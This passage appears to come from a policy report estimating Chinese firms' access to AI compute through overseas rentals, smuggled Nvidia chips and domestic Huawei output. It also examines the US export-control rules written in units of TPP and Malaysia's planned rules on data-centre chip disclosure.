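A Chinese company can rent chips in Malaysia or Japan without importing them. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a $1.2 billion deal that gave Tencent access to 15,000 Nvidia B200s, or about 37,500 H100e, through a Japanese cloud company. Chinese customers have reserved much of the new capacity in South-East Asia on five- to seven-year contracts. As of May 2026, US law allowed these rentals.

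ChinaTalk estimates the total at about 1.03 million H100e, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. It used a Monte Carlo method to add up ranges for known projects, including a large cluster that ByteDance uses in Johor, Malaysia, then multiplied the result to allow for unreported projects. That multiplier is largely a guess, and the large US cloud companies would not tell ChinaTalk how much of their capacity serves Chinese firms.

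Other sources express rented capacity as a percentage, but not always of the same total. An analyst at Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, estimates that overseas data centres provide about 30% of the compute available to Chinese firms, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back*. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, argues that even a modest share of US cloud capacity could be raising China's compute by more than 60%. The two measures are related by:

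**Increase over owned compute = rented share ÷ (1 − rented share)**

If rented capacity is 30% of the total, it adds 43% to the capacity that isn't rented. ChinaTalk's figures put the share at 36% and the increase at 56%. The three estimates are closer than they look, because the 30% figure is a share of the total and the 60% figure is an increase.

Carnegie Endowment reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have used chips in South-East Asia to train their latest language models. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese firms can use rented capacity abroad for large training runs, citing the delay in sending data over long distances. That objection seems weak because the chips mostly exchange data with one another inside the data centre during training. Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad may be a bigger obstacle.

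The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, projected that rented capacity would grow from about 1 million H100e at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later. The projection predates November 2026, when the United States began requiring licences for large rentals to Chinese customers. The institute's figure for the end of 2026 is no higher than the one ChinaTalk had already published for an earlier date. At least one of the two figures is probably wrong, because capacity was growing.

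The new rules have made the projected growth much less likely. The Straits Times reports that at least two of Nvidia's server partners suspended deliveries to customers in South-East Asia. Bankers paused work on a $480 million loan for chips at a Malaysian data centre that would serve ByteDance. If rented capacity stayed at 1 million H100e through 2027, Chinese firms would have 1.8 million H100e less than the institute projected. That shortfall is about twice Huawei's output in 2026.

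### A forecast for 2026

Grunewald, who writes about chip export controls, gave a central forecast that China would acquire computing power equivalent to 320,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, excluding rentals, with a 90% range of 150,000 to 600,000. At about 2.5 H100e per B300, that is 800,000 H100e, with a range of 375,000 to 1.5 million.

| Source | Share of forecast | Forecast (H100e) | Evidence by late November 2026 |
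|---|---|---|---|
| Imported H200s | About 60% | 480,000 | Several firms received about 10,000 each |
| Huawei chips made in China | About 25% | 200,000 | About 880,000 H100e expected for the year |
| Smuggled chips and Huawei chips made illegally abroad | The rest | 120,000 | No count for 2026 |

The forecast wrongly assumed that China would admit chips that Washington had approved and Chinese companies wanted. Beijing kept most of them out, even though Nvidia could supply them. The stock in Hong Kong alone was larger than the 480,000 chips in the forecast.

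Grunewald also expected Huawei to produce much less because he thought the HBM shortage would limit it. Some of the 880,000 H100e may belong in the table's last row, because the 910Cs could contain TSMC dies. Excluding all 910Cs would still leave Huawei's output at about 550,000 H100e, almost three times the forecast.

These errors largely cancel, so the forecast looks accurate if only the total is checked. Huawei's output and a few tens of thousands of H200s come to more than 900,000 H100e, close to the central forecast of 800,000.

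### The account so far

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese firms have access to about 2.8 million H100e of compute, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. That includes 452,000 H100e of smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a higher median estimate for smuggled chips, 660,000 H100e. Using that figure instead would raise the total to about 3 million.

A companion ChinaTalk article also estimated 2.8 million, working from demand. It calculated that China's AI companies needed at least 558,000 H100e to train and run their models, and assumed that this was 20% of the whole stock. A share of 30% would give a total of 1.9 million, and 15% would give 3.7 million. The two writers compared results only after finishing, but their agreement depends heavily on the assumed 20%.

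Adding Huawei's 2026 output and the H200s that reached the mainland brings China's total to about 4 million H100e at the end of 2026, assuming rented capacity stays near 1 million. This estimate leaves out losses, new smuggling and other Chinese makers' output in 2026. If the world total reaches 53 million, as the earlier sales trend suggests, China's share will have fallen from about 15% to 8% in a year.

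| Line of the account | Estimate (H100e) | Range (H100e) | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | Mostly to the end of 2025 |
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | To the end of 2025 |
| Smuggled chips | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million | To the end of 2025 |
| Huawei's new output | 880,000 | At most 6% of Nvidia's output | Whole of 2026 |
| H200s admitted to the mainland | Tens of thousands | No full count | November 2026 |
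| H200s held in Hong Kong, not in use | 600,000 | None given | 5 November 2026 |
| Capacity rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million | Early 2026 |
| Rented capacity projected before the November rules | 2.8 million | None given | End of 2027 |

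## Estimating how many chips are smuggled into China

The 660,000 H100e of smuggled chips counted for China is a model estimate, because there are no published sales figures for smuggled chips. Epoch AI built the model in April 2026 from indictments and press investigations. It covers chips physically moved into China in breach of US export rules up to the end of 2025, and excludes chips abroad that Chinese firms rent.

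Every smuggled chip has to leave a lawful sales channel and then reach a buyer in China. Epoch AI calls the first step diversion and the second resale. The same chips pass through both, so an analyst can estimate the total at either step, and the two results should roughly agree.

### Diversion: counting alleged cases

The diversion estimate starts from known allegations:

**Smuggled chips = alleged chips × share that reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected**

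Epoch AI lists twelve alleged smuggling cases from 2024 and 2025, totaling about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two cases make up almost nine tenths of that computing power, with 141,000 H100e in one involving the server maker Supermicro and 111,000 H100e in one involving the cloud company Megaspeed. The other ten add up to about 30,000 H100e.

Some allegations are false and some attempts fail, so the second term lowers the total. A Texas case shows how large the correction can be. KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025) reports that the owner of Hao Global admitted smuggling H100s and H200s, and that prosecutors said they had stopped about $100 million of the goods from leaving. At $25,000–30,000 per chip, $160 million would buy 5,300 to 6,400 chips. Epoch AI counts only the 1,776 that, according to the plea deal, apparently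 reached China.

Epoch AI assumes that about 80% of what the sources report is accurate, with a 90% range of 61–94%, and adds a separate range for each case. Its results imply that these corrections leave about 132,000 H100e, or 47% of the alleged total.

### The detection rate

The last term in the formula has the largest effect. Epoch AI assumes that journalists and investigators have detected about 25% of smuggling. The table shows how the total changes with that rate, for the corrected figure and for the allegations at face value:

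| Share detected | Total if 132,000 H100e of the alleged chips arrived | Total if all 282,000 arrived |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 million | 2.8 million |
| 25% | 530,000 | 1.1 million |
| 40% | 330,000 | 710,000 |
| 60% | 220,000 | 470,000 |
| 80% | 165,000 | 350,000 |

Raising the figure from 10% to 80% divides the total by eight. Epoch AI gives a range of 10–80% in the main text but 10–60% in a footnote. The model probably uses the footnote's range, because the median there, 24.5%, is the geometric mean of 10% and 60%.

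No one has measured the detection rate for AI chip smuggling, so Epoch AI uses rates for other crimes. Studies suggest that authorities detect about 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud. Epoch AI argues that these are better comparisons than drug seizures because an investigator who catches a repeat offender can also use records to uncover earlier deals. But investigations can stay secret for a long time. In the Supermicro case, for example, US officials put a hold on shipments to the buyer long before prosecutors made the allegations public.

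The diversion model gives a median of 530,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI also calls it "almost certain" that the true total exceeds 300,000, but its diversion model alone doesn't support that much confidence. If the model's results are roughly symmetric on a logarithmic scale, they imply about a one-in-five chance that the total is below 300,000.

The detection rate also has to change as new cases emerge. Suppose prosecutors reveal a 2025 scheme involving 20,000 H100e. Keeping the rate at 25% would add 80,000 H100e to the estimated total, even though that total may already include the scheme as undetected smuggling. If it does, the rate should rise and the total should stay about the same.

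### Resale: counting sellers in China

The resale estimate starts with the market inside China, where selling these chips is not illegal:

**Smuggled chips = vendors × chips per vendor ÷ share sold through brokers**

Reporters supplied most of the evidence. In July 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* identified more than 70 distributors and contacted 25 of them. A month later the *New York Times* found almost 100 shops that claimed to sell restricted chips. Many vendors sold dozens of chips a month, but one described a single order for 2,000.

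For 2024, Epoch AI uses a 90% range of 38 to 150 vendors. It widens this to 20 to 200 for 2025 because fewer reports that year counted vendors. For most of the period, it assumes a vendor sells between 204 and 12,000 chips a year, a 95% range from an earlier study by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

In the middle of those ranges, 75 vendors would each have sold about 1,600 chips in 2024, or 120,000 together. Epoch AI estimates that 82% of smuggled chips pass through brokers, which raises the total to about 146,000. A few very large sellers can raise the total further. If sales per vendor follow a lognormal distribution over the same range, their mean is about 2,700 chips, and the total would be 247,000.

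The *Financial Times* found evidence of such a seller. It reported that Chinese buyers obtained more than $1 billion of restricted chips between April and July 2025, when the US also restricted Nvidia's H20, and that one company accounted for almost $400 million of this. Epoch AI converts the $1 billion into about 24,000 chips, so the company's share would be about 9,600 chips in one quarter, or 38,000 a year. In the model, a vendor can therefore sell at a yearly rate of up to 40,000 chips during those months.

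Epoch AI's model combines a shock that affects all vendors' sales with separate variation for each vendor. Giving every vendor the same sales in each simulation would make the range unrealistically wide, while treating their sales as independent would make it too narrow because high and low values would cancel out. The model's median estimate is 700,000 H100e, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

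CNAS (2025) searched three online marketplaces and found 132 Chinese listings for restricted chips, though the search did not cover every listing. Server listings had an average of about 1,200 chips in stock and card listings about 400, which implied roughly 100,000 H100s on sale in December 2024. CNAS calls the data patchy and probably unreliable. Two brokers could list the same chips, and the stock on sale at one moment does not show how many chips are sold in a year.

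### Combining the two estimates

In each Monte Carlo draw, Epoch AI takes a weighted average of the two models' results, giving diversion more weight because it has more cases with specific quantities. The combined median is 660,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This is higher than a weighted average of the two medians, which would be below 615,000 with more weight on diversion.

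For example, suppose two models each give equal chances to totals of 300,000, 600,000 and 1.2 million, so each has a median of 600,000. Averaging one draw from each model gives nine equally likely pairs, and the median of their averages is 750,000, because a high draw raises an average by more than a low draw reduces it. The range also narrows, because an average of 300,000 requires two low draws, which occur in only one of the nine pairs.

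The next table applies four methods to Epoch AI's two results. It treats both as lognormal distributions and assumes a weight of 60% for diversion.

| Method | Median (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Average independent draws | 660,000 | 290,000–1.5 million |
| Average independent draws on a logarithmic scale | 590,000 | 270,000–1.3 million |
| Average draws that always rise and fall together | 600,000 | 200,000–1.9 million |
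| Use a draw from one model or the other | 590,000 | 190,000–1.9 million |

The first row almost reproduces the published result. The other rows suggest that about 60,000 H100e of the median comes from the averaging method rather than from evidence.

The narrower range is justified only if the two models' errors are independent. The models share five cases, but these total only about 9,200 H100e. The overlap could be larger, because some of the servers in the *Financial Times* investigation may belong to the Supermicro case. That would make the agreement between the estimates less informative, but it would not count any chip twice, because the method averages the estimates instead of adding them.

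Both models also depend on the same researchers' judgement about which chips smugglers carried. But the models' most uncertain inputs, the detection rate and sales per vendor, come from different evidence, so some narrowing of the range is reasonable. A median near 600,000 and a range somewhat wider than the published one would fit the evidence better.

### The Supermicro case

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people associated with Supermicro, including a co-founder, with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of servers to China. They did not charge the company, according to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer*.

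Prosecutors allege that most of the servers went to China, but they specify only $510 million worth, which arrived in April and May 2025. Epoch AI assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion of servers arrived. Counting only the $510 million would reduce the estimate for this case from 141,000 H100e to about 29,000.

The servers' power demand gives a rough check on whether they stayed in Thailand. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, writes that a Bangkok company reportedly received them. They would need more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, and Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts in total. The power figures used earlier for OpenAI give about 140 megawatts for this mix of chips. The servers therefore probably did not all stay in Thailand, but this does not establish where they went.

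In October 2026 one of the three defendants, a contractor, pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls (The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). The co-founder pleaded not guilty, with a trial set for 2 November, and the third defendant was a fugitive (Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*). The plea makes it much more likely than it seemed in April that the scheme existed, but it does not show how many chips reached China.

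### Megaspeed: comparing imports with an inventory

Megaspeed, a Singapore company, rents Nvidia chips in South-East Asia to Chinese customers. No seizure or confession supports its place on the list of cases. The figure comes from comparing two records:

**Unaccounted-for chips = chips imported − chips found**

Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, at a cost of at least $4.6 billion. Nvidia catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, 50,000 (37%) fewer than the company imported. Epoch AI assumes that most of those 50,000 were Blackwells, so it counts them as 111,000 H100 equivalents (H100e).

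A chip missing from the inventory could be in a warehouse, in transit or at a site that Nvidia did not visit, rather than in China. Because installation takes time, some recent imports would be missing from data centres even if Megaspeed kept every chip. Epoch AI therefore assumes that anywhere from none to all of the 50,000 chips reached China.

Nvidia later said it had visited more Megaspeed warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips. But Grunewald notes that Nvidia has not said how many it found there, and that two of the eight data-centre operators on Nvidia's list of visits said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. A published list of serial numbers and locations would be much better evidence than either claim.

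At the midpoints of Epoch AI's ranges, Megaspeed accounts for about 55,000 of the 190,000 H100e on the diversion side before the general corrections. If none of its chips reached China and the detection rate stayed at 25%, the diversion median would fall from 530,000 to roughly 380,000. If all 50,000 chips did, the median would rise to about 680,000.

The investigations were still open at the start of December 2026:

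- **United States.** The Commerce and Justice Departments confirmed a criminal investigation in November, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*. On 23 November, the US put Megaspeed on its Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies it names.
- **Singapore.** The Ministry of Home Affairs, in *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), said that police had found insufficient evidence of false declarations by the company's former chief executive. They are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people.
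- **Malaysia.** The government denied that it had cleared Megaspeed and was checking for illegal re-exports, as Tan (2026), in *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports*, reported.

Megaspeed denies smuggling. Reuters examined 110 of the company's contracts, orders and financing documents from 2024 and 2025, worth $13.3 billion in total. Mediafax's *Afaceri de 13,3 miliarde de dolari cu tehnologie Nvidia* reports that the documents do not show illegal shipments to China. The $13.3 billion is a poor measure of deliveries because it is almost three times the value of the known imports, and customers can cancel orders or sign several documents for one purchase.

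The import count of 136,000 may also be too low. Nvidia says it stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, but Bloomberg found that Megaspeed imported $787 million of Nvidia chips after that (Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*). The count would not include any chips that arrived after November 2025.

### Other evidence since April 2026

Trade statistics provide a check that does not require a detection rate. According to a September 2026 analysis summarised in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the prices and chip mixes in the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases, the $3.2 billion gap would equal 180,000–210,000 H100e, about 30% of the combined estimate.

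That conversion assumes that the whole gap consists of restricted AI servers at their original prices. Resale prices can be 1.5 to 2 times as high, which would reduce the figure to between 90,000 and 140,000. Two countries' records can also differ because goods pass through a third country or customs officers classify them differently. The gap is evidence of large-scale smuggling on this route, but it is a weak basis for an exact number.

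Direct records cover much smaller quantities. C4ADS (2026), a US non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026. It also identified 50 diverted shipments worth $13.4 million from 2023 to 2025, enough for roughly 500 chips. C4ADS says these figures are almost certainly too low, because it counted only chips named in the documents.

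Loan filings provide evidence from inside China. Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia Pares Gains As Report Traces Shipment Of Restricted AI Blackwell Chips* (2026) describes a Bloomberg investigation that traced Blackwell servers to a Shanghai data-centre project. One company had pledged a rack of them as security for a $14 million loan. Bloomberg had no evidence that Megaspeed diverted the hardware, and it was unclear whether the US had authorised the exports.

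The Information reported a much larger allegation, citing two people who know Megaspeed's former chief executive. According to Grunewald, they said she had helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips, worth at least $7.5 billion, into China. That exceeds the 157,000 chips in all twelve cases on Epoch AI's list. Some chips may be included in both figures, so adding them could count those chips twice.

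In November the US agencies counted 17 defendants in six investigations, according to Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its 'no sell'*. Singapore charged a fifth person and two more companies that month over false statements to server suppliers (Singapore Police Force's *Fifth Individual and Two Additional Companies Charged* (2026)). The number of defendants is a poor guide to the number of chips smuggled, because one large case can involve more chips than dozens of small ones.

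### The CNAS and ChinaTalk estimates

CNAS estimated smuggling in 2024, and ChinaTalk used that estimate as the starting point for a 2025 figure. Epoch AI compares both with its own results:

| | Earlier estimate, chips | Epoch AI, chips | Earlier estimate, H100e (90% range) | Epoch AI, H100e (90% range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 (CNAS) | 136,000 | 169,000 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
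| 2025 (ChinaTalk) | 216,000 | 280,000 | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.29 million) |
| Both years | 378,000 | 466,000 | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.59 million) |

The two-year medians are higher than the sums of the annual ones because medians of skewed distributions do not add up exactly.

Epoch AI's chip counts are 24% higher than CNAS's for 2024 and 30% higher than ChinaTalk's for 2025, but its H100e figures are 54% higher in both years. The gap is wider in H100e because Epoch AI assumes a more powerful mix of chips. For 2024, it assumes that about 83% were H100s or H200s, compared with about 67% in the CNAS estimate, which includes more of the older A100s. For 2025, it assumes that about half were Blackwells, a larger share than ChinaTalk assumes. The Supermicro indictment and the *Financial Times* investigation both support a large Blackwell share.

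The agreement between the estimates is not independent confirmation, because ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure and Epoch AI took much of its resale model from CNAS. ChinaTalk's range for 2025 also looks too narrow. Its high end is only about three times its low end, compared with 45 times for the CNAS range for chips in 2024.

Given the earlier counts of domestic and legally imported chips, smuggled chips would make up 25% of the computing power Chinese firms owned at the end of 2025 if they totaled 452,000 H100e, and 33% if they totaled 660,000. Across Epoch AI's 90% range, the share runs from 18% to 54%.

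## Export rules written in units of computing power

The United States has tried to limit China's computing power with rules that restrict which chips exporters may ship, how much computing power a country may receive, how large exports may be relative to US sales, and how much capacity foreign data centres may rent out. All of these rules use TPP, the measure of peak speed explained earlier.

| What the rule limits | Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
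|---|---|---|
| Each chip | TPP and performance density | In force since November 2023 |
| A country's total imports | TPP per country | BIS never enforced it and rescinded it in November 2026 |
| Exports relative to US sales | Half the TPP shipped to US customers | Took effect in January 2026, but Nvidia has stopped shipping |
| Capacity rented to Chinese firms | 12 million TPP | In force since 19 November 2026 |

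### Limits on single chips

BIS's first controls on AI chips, in October 2022, covered chips that were both fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which had the H100's peak speed but slower links. A year later BIS replaced the test of link speed with one of performance density, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) explains. The measure is:

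**Performance density = TPP ÷ die area in square millimetres**

The strictest controls apply to a data-centre chip if its total processing performance (TPP) is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 5.92. The H100 meets both conditions. It has a TPP of 15,832 and a die of 814 square millimetres, which give it a performance density of 19.4.

The density test stops a chipmaker from avoiding the TPP limit by splitting a chip into smaller ones. A chip one quarter the size of an H100 would have a TPP of only 3,958, but its density would still be 19.4. Some weaker chips fall into a "grey zone", where the exporter must notify BIS before shipping.

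These tests do not cap the number of chips. Nvidia designed the H20, with a TPP of about 2,370, to stay below the limits, and China bought about 1.5 million of them.

### A limit on each country's total

In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, officially the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. It would have required a licence to export advanced AI chips anywhere in the world. The rule sorted countries into tiers, with 18 in the most favoured one, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule*. Most other countries would each have received an allocation of about 790 million TPP for 2025–2027, equivalent to about 50,000 H100s. The existing restrictions on China would have stayed in place.

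An allocation in TPP allows fewer chips as chips get faster. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) lists a TPP of 36,000 for the B200 and 54,000 for the B300, so the same allocation would cover about 22,000 B200s or 14,600 B300s. A B300 counts as 3.4 H100s by TPP but equals only about 2.5 H100e, because TPP uses whichever number format gives the highest result and the B300 is especially fast with 4-bit numbers.

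The rule also had an exception for small orders totaling up to 26.9 million TPP a year. According to JD Supra, buyers had to tell BIS when they reached that limit, and exporters had to notify BIS before any shipment of 3.2 million TPP or more, about 200 H100s.

BIS announced in May 2025, the month companies were due to start complying, that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. A year later, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that this announcement was also a "rule". The announcement therefore could not formally take effect until BIS submitted it to Congress, according to Holland & Knight (2026). Whether it had taken effect mattered much less in practice after BIS formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule in November 2026.

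### Exports tied to US sales

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) changed how it reviews licences to sell chips such as the H200 to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The H200 and AMD's MI325X, which has a TPP of 20,919, fall within these limits, but Blackwell chips such as the B200 exceed them. TPP does not reflect a chip's memory, and the bandwidth limit partly corrects for this.

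Sales to China depend directly on US sales of the same product:

**TPP exported to China and Macau ≤ 50% of TPP shipped to US customers for use in the US**

Both amounts are cumulative, and the US amount runs from the product's first commercial shipment to the date of the licence application. Nvidia could therefore send China one H200 for every two it had delivered to US customers for domestic use. An order for 2 million would require 4 million US deliveries. Nvidia said it had sold 4 million Hopper chips of all kinds, including H100s, outside China by late 2025, so the cap would have kept H200 exports well below 2 million.

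Because the cap looks back over a product's whole history, it says little about present shortages. A chip that sold well in the United States two years ago leaves plenty of room for exports even if US customers are now waiting for it. BIS therefore also requires the exporter to certify, with supporting data, that:

- the US has enough of the product, and exports will not delay US customers' existing or new orders for any of the exporter's advanced chips, allowing for normal lead times
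- making chips for China will not divert foundry capacity from similar or better chips for US users.

The second condition mentions only foundries, although memory was probably the scarcest input in 2026. A memory shortage would still matter under the first condition if it delayed a US order.

The exporter must report how many units of the product it has shipped to US customers, a number that Nvidia does not normally publish. An independent US laboratory must also check each shipment's specifications, though it may test a sample. BIS can use these records to check the ratio, but outside researchers can't see them.

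Some members of Congress wanted to put a similar priority for US buyers into law. The GAIN AI Act would have required chipmakers to offer advanced chips to US customers before selling them to China and other countries under US arms embargoes. The Senate included it in its version of the annual defence bill in October 2025, but Congress left it out of the final law that December. The act's test was whether US buyers wanted the chips, so it could have blocked a sale within the 50% cap.

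### A limit on rented capacity

None of these limits clearly stopped a Chinese company from renting chips in another country. BIS addressed this with a rule on remote access that took effect on 19 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if they know the centre gives certain companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total. The rule covers companies that are headquartered, or whose parent company is headquartered, in Macau or in any of 22 countries under US arms embargoes, including China.

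The threshold is equivalent to about 750 H100s. The computation they could perform follows from the earlier formula:

1. Number of chips: 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 758 H100s.
2. Computation per chip in 100 days, at 40% of peak 16-bit speed: 3.42e21 FLOP.
3. Total: 758 × 3.42e21 = 2.6e24 FLOP.

With 8-bit numbers, the total would be 5.2e24. At the 16-bit rate, 758 H100s would need more than a year to reach the EU's threshold of 1e25 FLOP and over 50 years to complete a 5e26 FLOP run. The limit is therefore far below what a company needs to train a leading model, and it restricts smaller training runs and inference too. Five racks of Nvidia's GB200 system, with 72 chips each, exceed the limit, and Tencent's 15,000 rented B200s have about 45 times the computing power it allows.

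A low threshold makes it harder to avoid the rule by splitting a cluster. BIS adds up capacity across "linked data centers", which Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes as separate sites networked into one pooled resource. Chinese firms would need almost 1,400 unlinked sites below the threshold to keep all of the roughly 1.03 million H100e they rent abroad.

The rule limits computing capacity regardless of how long it is used. Using 7,580 H100s for ten days takes the same chip time as using 758 for 100 days, but 7,580 is ten times the threshold. A customer could use 750 H100s all year without reaching it.

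BIS also reinterpreted a 2023 rule that requires a licence for chips exported "for an entity" based in China. It now says the rule has always covered chips in a data centre where such a company uses more than half of the compute. The two tests can give different results. A Chinese company that rents 600 of a data centre's 1,000 H100s is above 50% but below 12 million TPP. If it rents 10,000 out of 100,000, it is far above 12 million TPP but has only 10% of the compute.

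According to National Law Review's article, the new rule does not cover rented capacity in data centres inside the United States, because chips installed there have not left the country. The rule also exempts capacity that a company uses only for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and content, if the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS.

Its legal basis is uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to its export regulations. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given it authority over remote access, but Congress has not passed the bill. A court could therefore find that BIS may control shipments of chips but not every rental of their computing time.

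### The records that companies must keep

To enforce the threshold, BIS needs to know who rents the chips as well as who buys them. It expects chip sellers to obtain records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including whether Chinese companies own or control those customers, directly or indirectly. If the data centre won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use unless the seller can resolve the doubt.

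If a data centre's owner or operator starts renting more than the permitted capacity to Chinese firms after delivery, it must get a licence, according to a separate National Law Review article on the rule (2026). Those that were already doing so have 90 days from 19 November, or until 17 February 2027, to get one.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of smuggling. Recipients with US headquarters or a US parent are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. Each report must list:

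- the companies involved and their ultimate parents
- the destination and any further users
- the product, its TPP and the quantity
- the date of the transaction.

Together with licence records, these reports could give BIS a far better count of chips entering the five countries than researchers can get from trade statistics. The reports cover only additions, so BIS would still have to find out whether the chips stayed there. They also start in late 2026, after many of the chips in these countries arrived.

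### Malaysia's planned disclosure rule

Some governments, such as Malaysia's, have little information about who imports and uses AI chips. Malaysia has required permits to export high-performance US AI chips since July 2025 but does not require a licence to import them. Data centres also do not have to disclose their users, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. On 1 December 2026 the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told Parliament, "We do not even know who is importing these chips." He has asked Washington for a list of the importers, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*.

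Johari had announced in November that Malaysian law would require data centres to disclose how many GPUs they import and how much electricity they use. At the time, 55 of Malaysia's 117 approved data-centre projects were operating, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026). The disclosure will cover only GPUs subject to US export controls, so a count based on it would miss Huawei's chips. The government expects to present its data-centre bill to Parliament in 2027 (The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026)).

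Malaysia could use import declarations and export permits to keep the basic account of chips for its own territory, and inspectors could compare the result with the chips they find. But the account needs a starting stock, which nobody has recorded. Johari also did not say whether companies would have to declare chip models and serial numbers. Malaysia would need the models to convert the count into TPP, and the serial numbers to catch an operator who showed inspectors the same chips at two sites.

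Electricity use is a much weaker check, because an operator could replace missing Blackwells with a larger number of older chips and use the same amount of power. By the earlier figures for power per chip, 100 megawatts of computing equipment could be 108,000 A100s, 69,000 H100s or 48,000 Blackwells.

Even an honest operator may not know who uses the chips. Colocation companies, which provide buildings and power for other firms' servers, may have little information about their tenants' customers. People in the industry estimate that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market. If that half contained only H100s, it would provide about 480,000 H100e. The figure would be higher with Blackwells and lower with ordinary servers.

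### Does a chip sold to China reduce US supply?

The argument for giving US buyers priority is that chips are scarce, so each chip sold to China leaves another buyer without one. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese companies had ordered more than 2 million H200s for 2026, while Nvidia had 700,000 in stock. Nvidia denied that licensed sales to China would affect its ability to supply US customers.

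Selling China the 700,000 chips that already existed would reduce US supply only if US companies would otherwise have bought them. Nvidia would have had to produce the other 1.3 million, and the effect on other customers depends on which input is scarce.

The most likely shortage is in memory. At 141 GB each, 1.3 million H200s contain about 183 million GB of high-bandwidth memory, enough for about 640,000 B300s, which would provide 1.6 million H100e. If Nvidia could not obtain extra memory, the Chinese orders would have left other customers with about that much less computing power. If the shortage was in powered data-centre space, US companies could not have run the extra chips immediately.

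Nvidia's denial covered only US customers, so it could be accurate even if memory was scarce. Buyers in Europe or the Middle East might have waited longer instead. Outsiders cannot check this because Nvidia's delivery times for each customer are not public.

The possible loss to US buyers, 1.6 million H100e, is about 5% of the roughly 33 million that makers will sell in 2026 if sales follow the earlier trend. But 2 million H200s would have added about 70% to the roughly 2.8 million H100e available to Chinese companies. The case for restricting these exports is therefore stronger if it is based on what China would gain than on what US buyers would lose.

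Beijing kept most of the H200s out. The 600,000 stored in Hong Kong are fewer than the 700,000 Nvidia reportedly had in stock, so Nvidia may not have needed to make new chips for these orders.

### Do controls slow China or speed up its own industry?

Supporters of export controls argue that the controls deprive Chinese developers of compute. Critics reply that they encourage Chinese companies to buy domestic chips, which gives Huawei and its rivals money and customers. Both effects can occur together, so the size and timing of each matter.

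Tencent's statements the day before the remote-access rule took effect support both arguments. Its president, Martin Lau, said the restrictions would probably slow work on its next AI model but speed up the development of Chinese chips. Its chief strategy officer, James Mitchell, expected no substantial harm to cloud revenue, because Tencent's cloud business mainly runs inference, which needs only a "surprisingly limited number" of domestic chips (The Straits Times' *Tencent says new US chip curbs won’t hurt cloud revenue*).

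Alibaba warned that the rule could affect its data-centre expansion abroad, according to CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company might scale back its target of more than 20 gigawatts worldwide by 2032. But Fong reports in *Alibaba bets on T-Head chips as US closes remote AI compute loophole* that Alibaba is already training its next Qwen model on its own chips and expects most of its new AI processors to be domestic from 2027.

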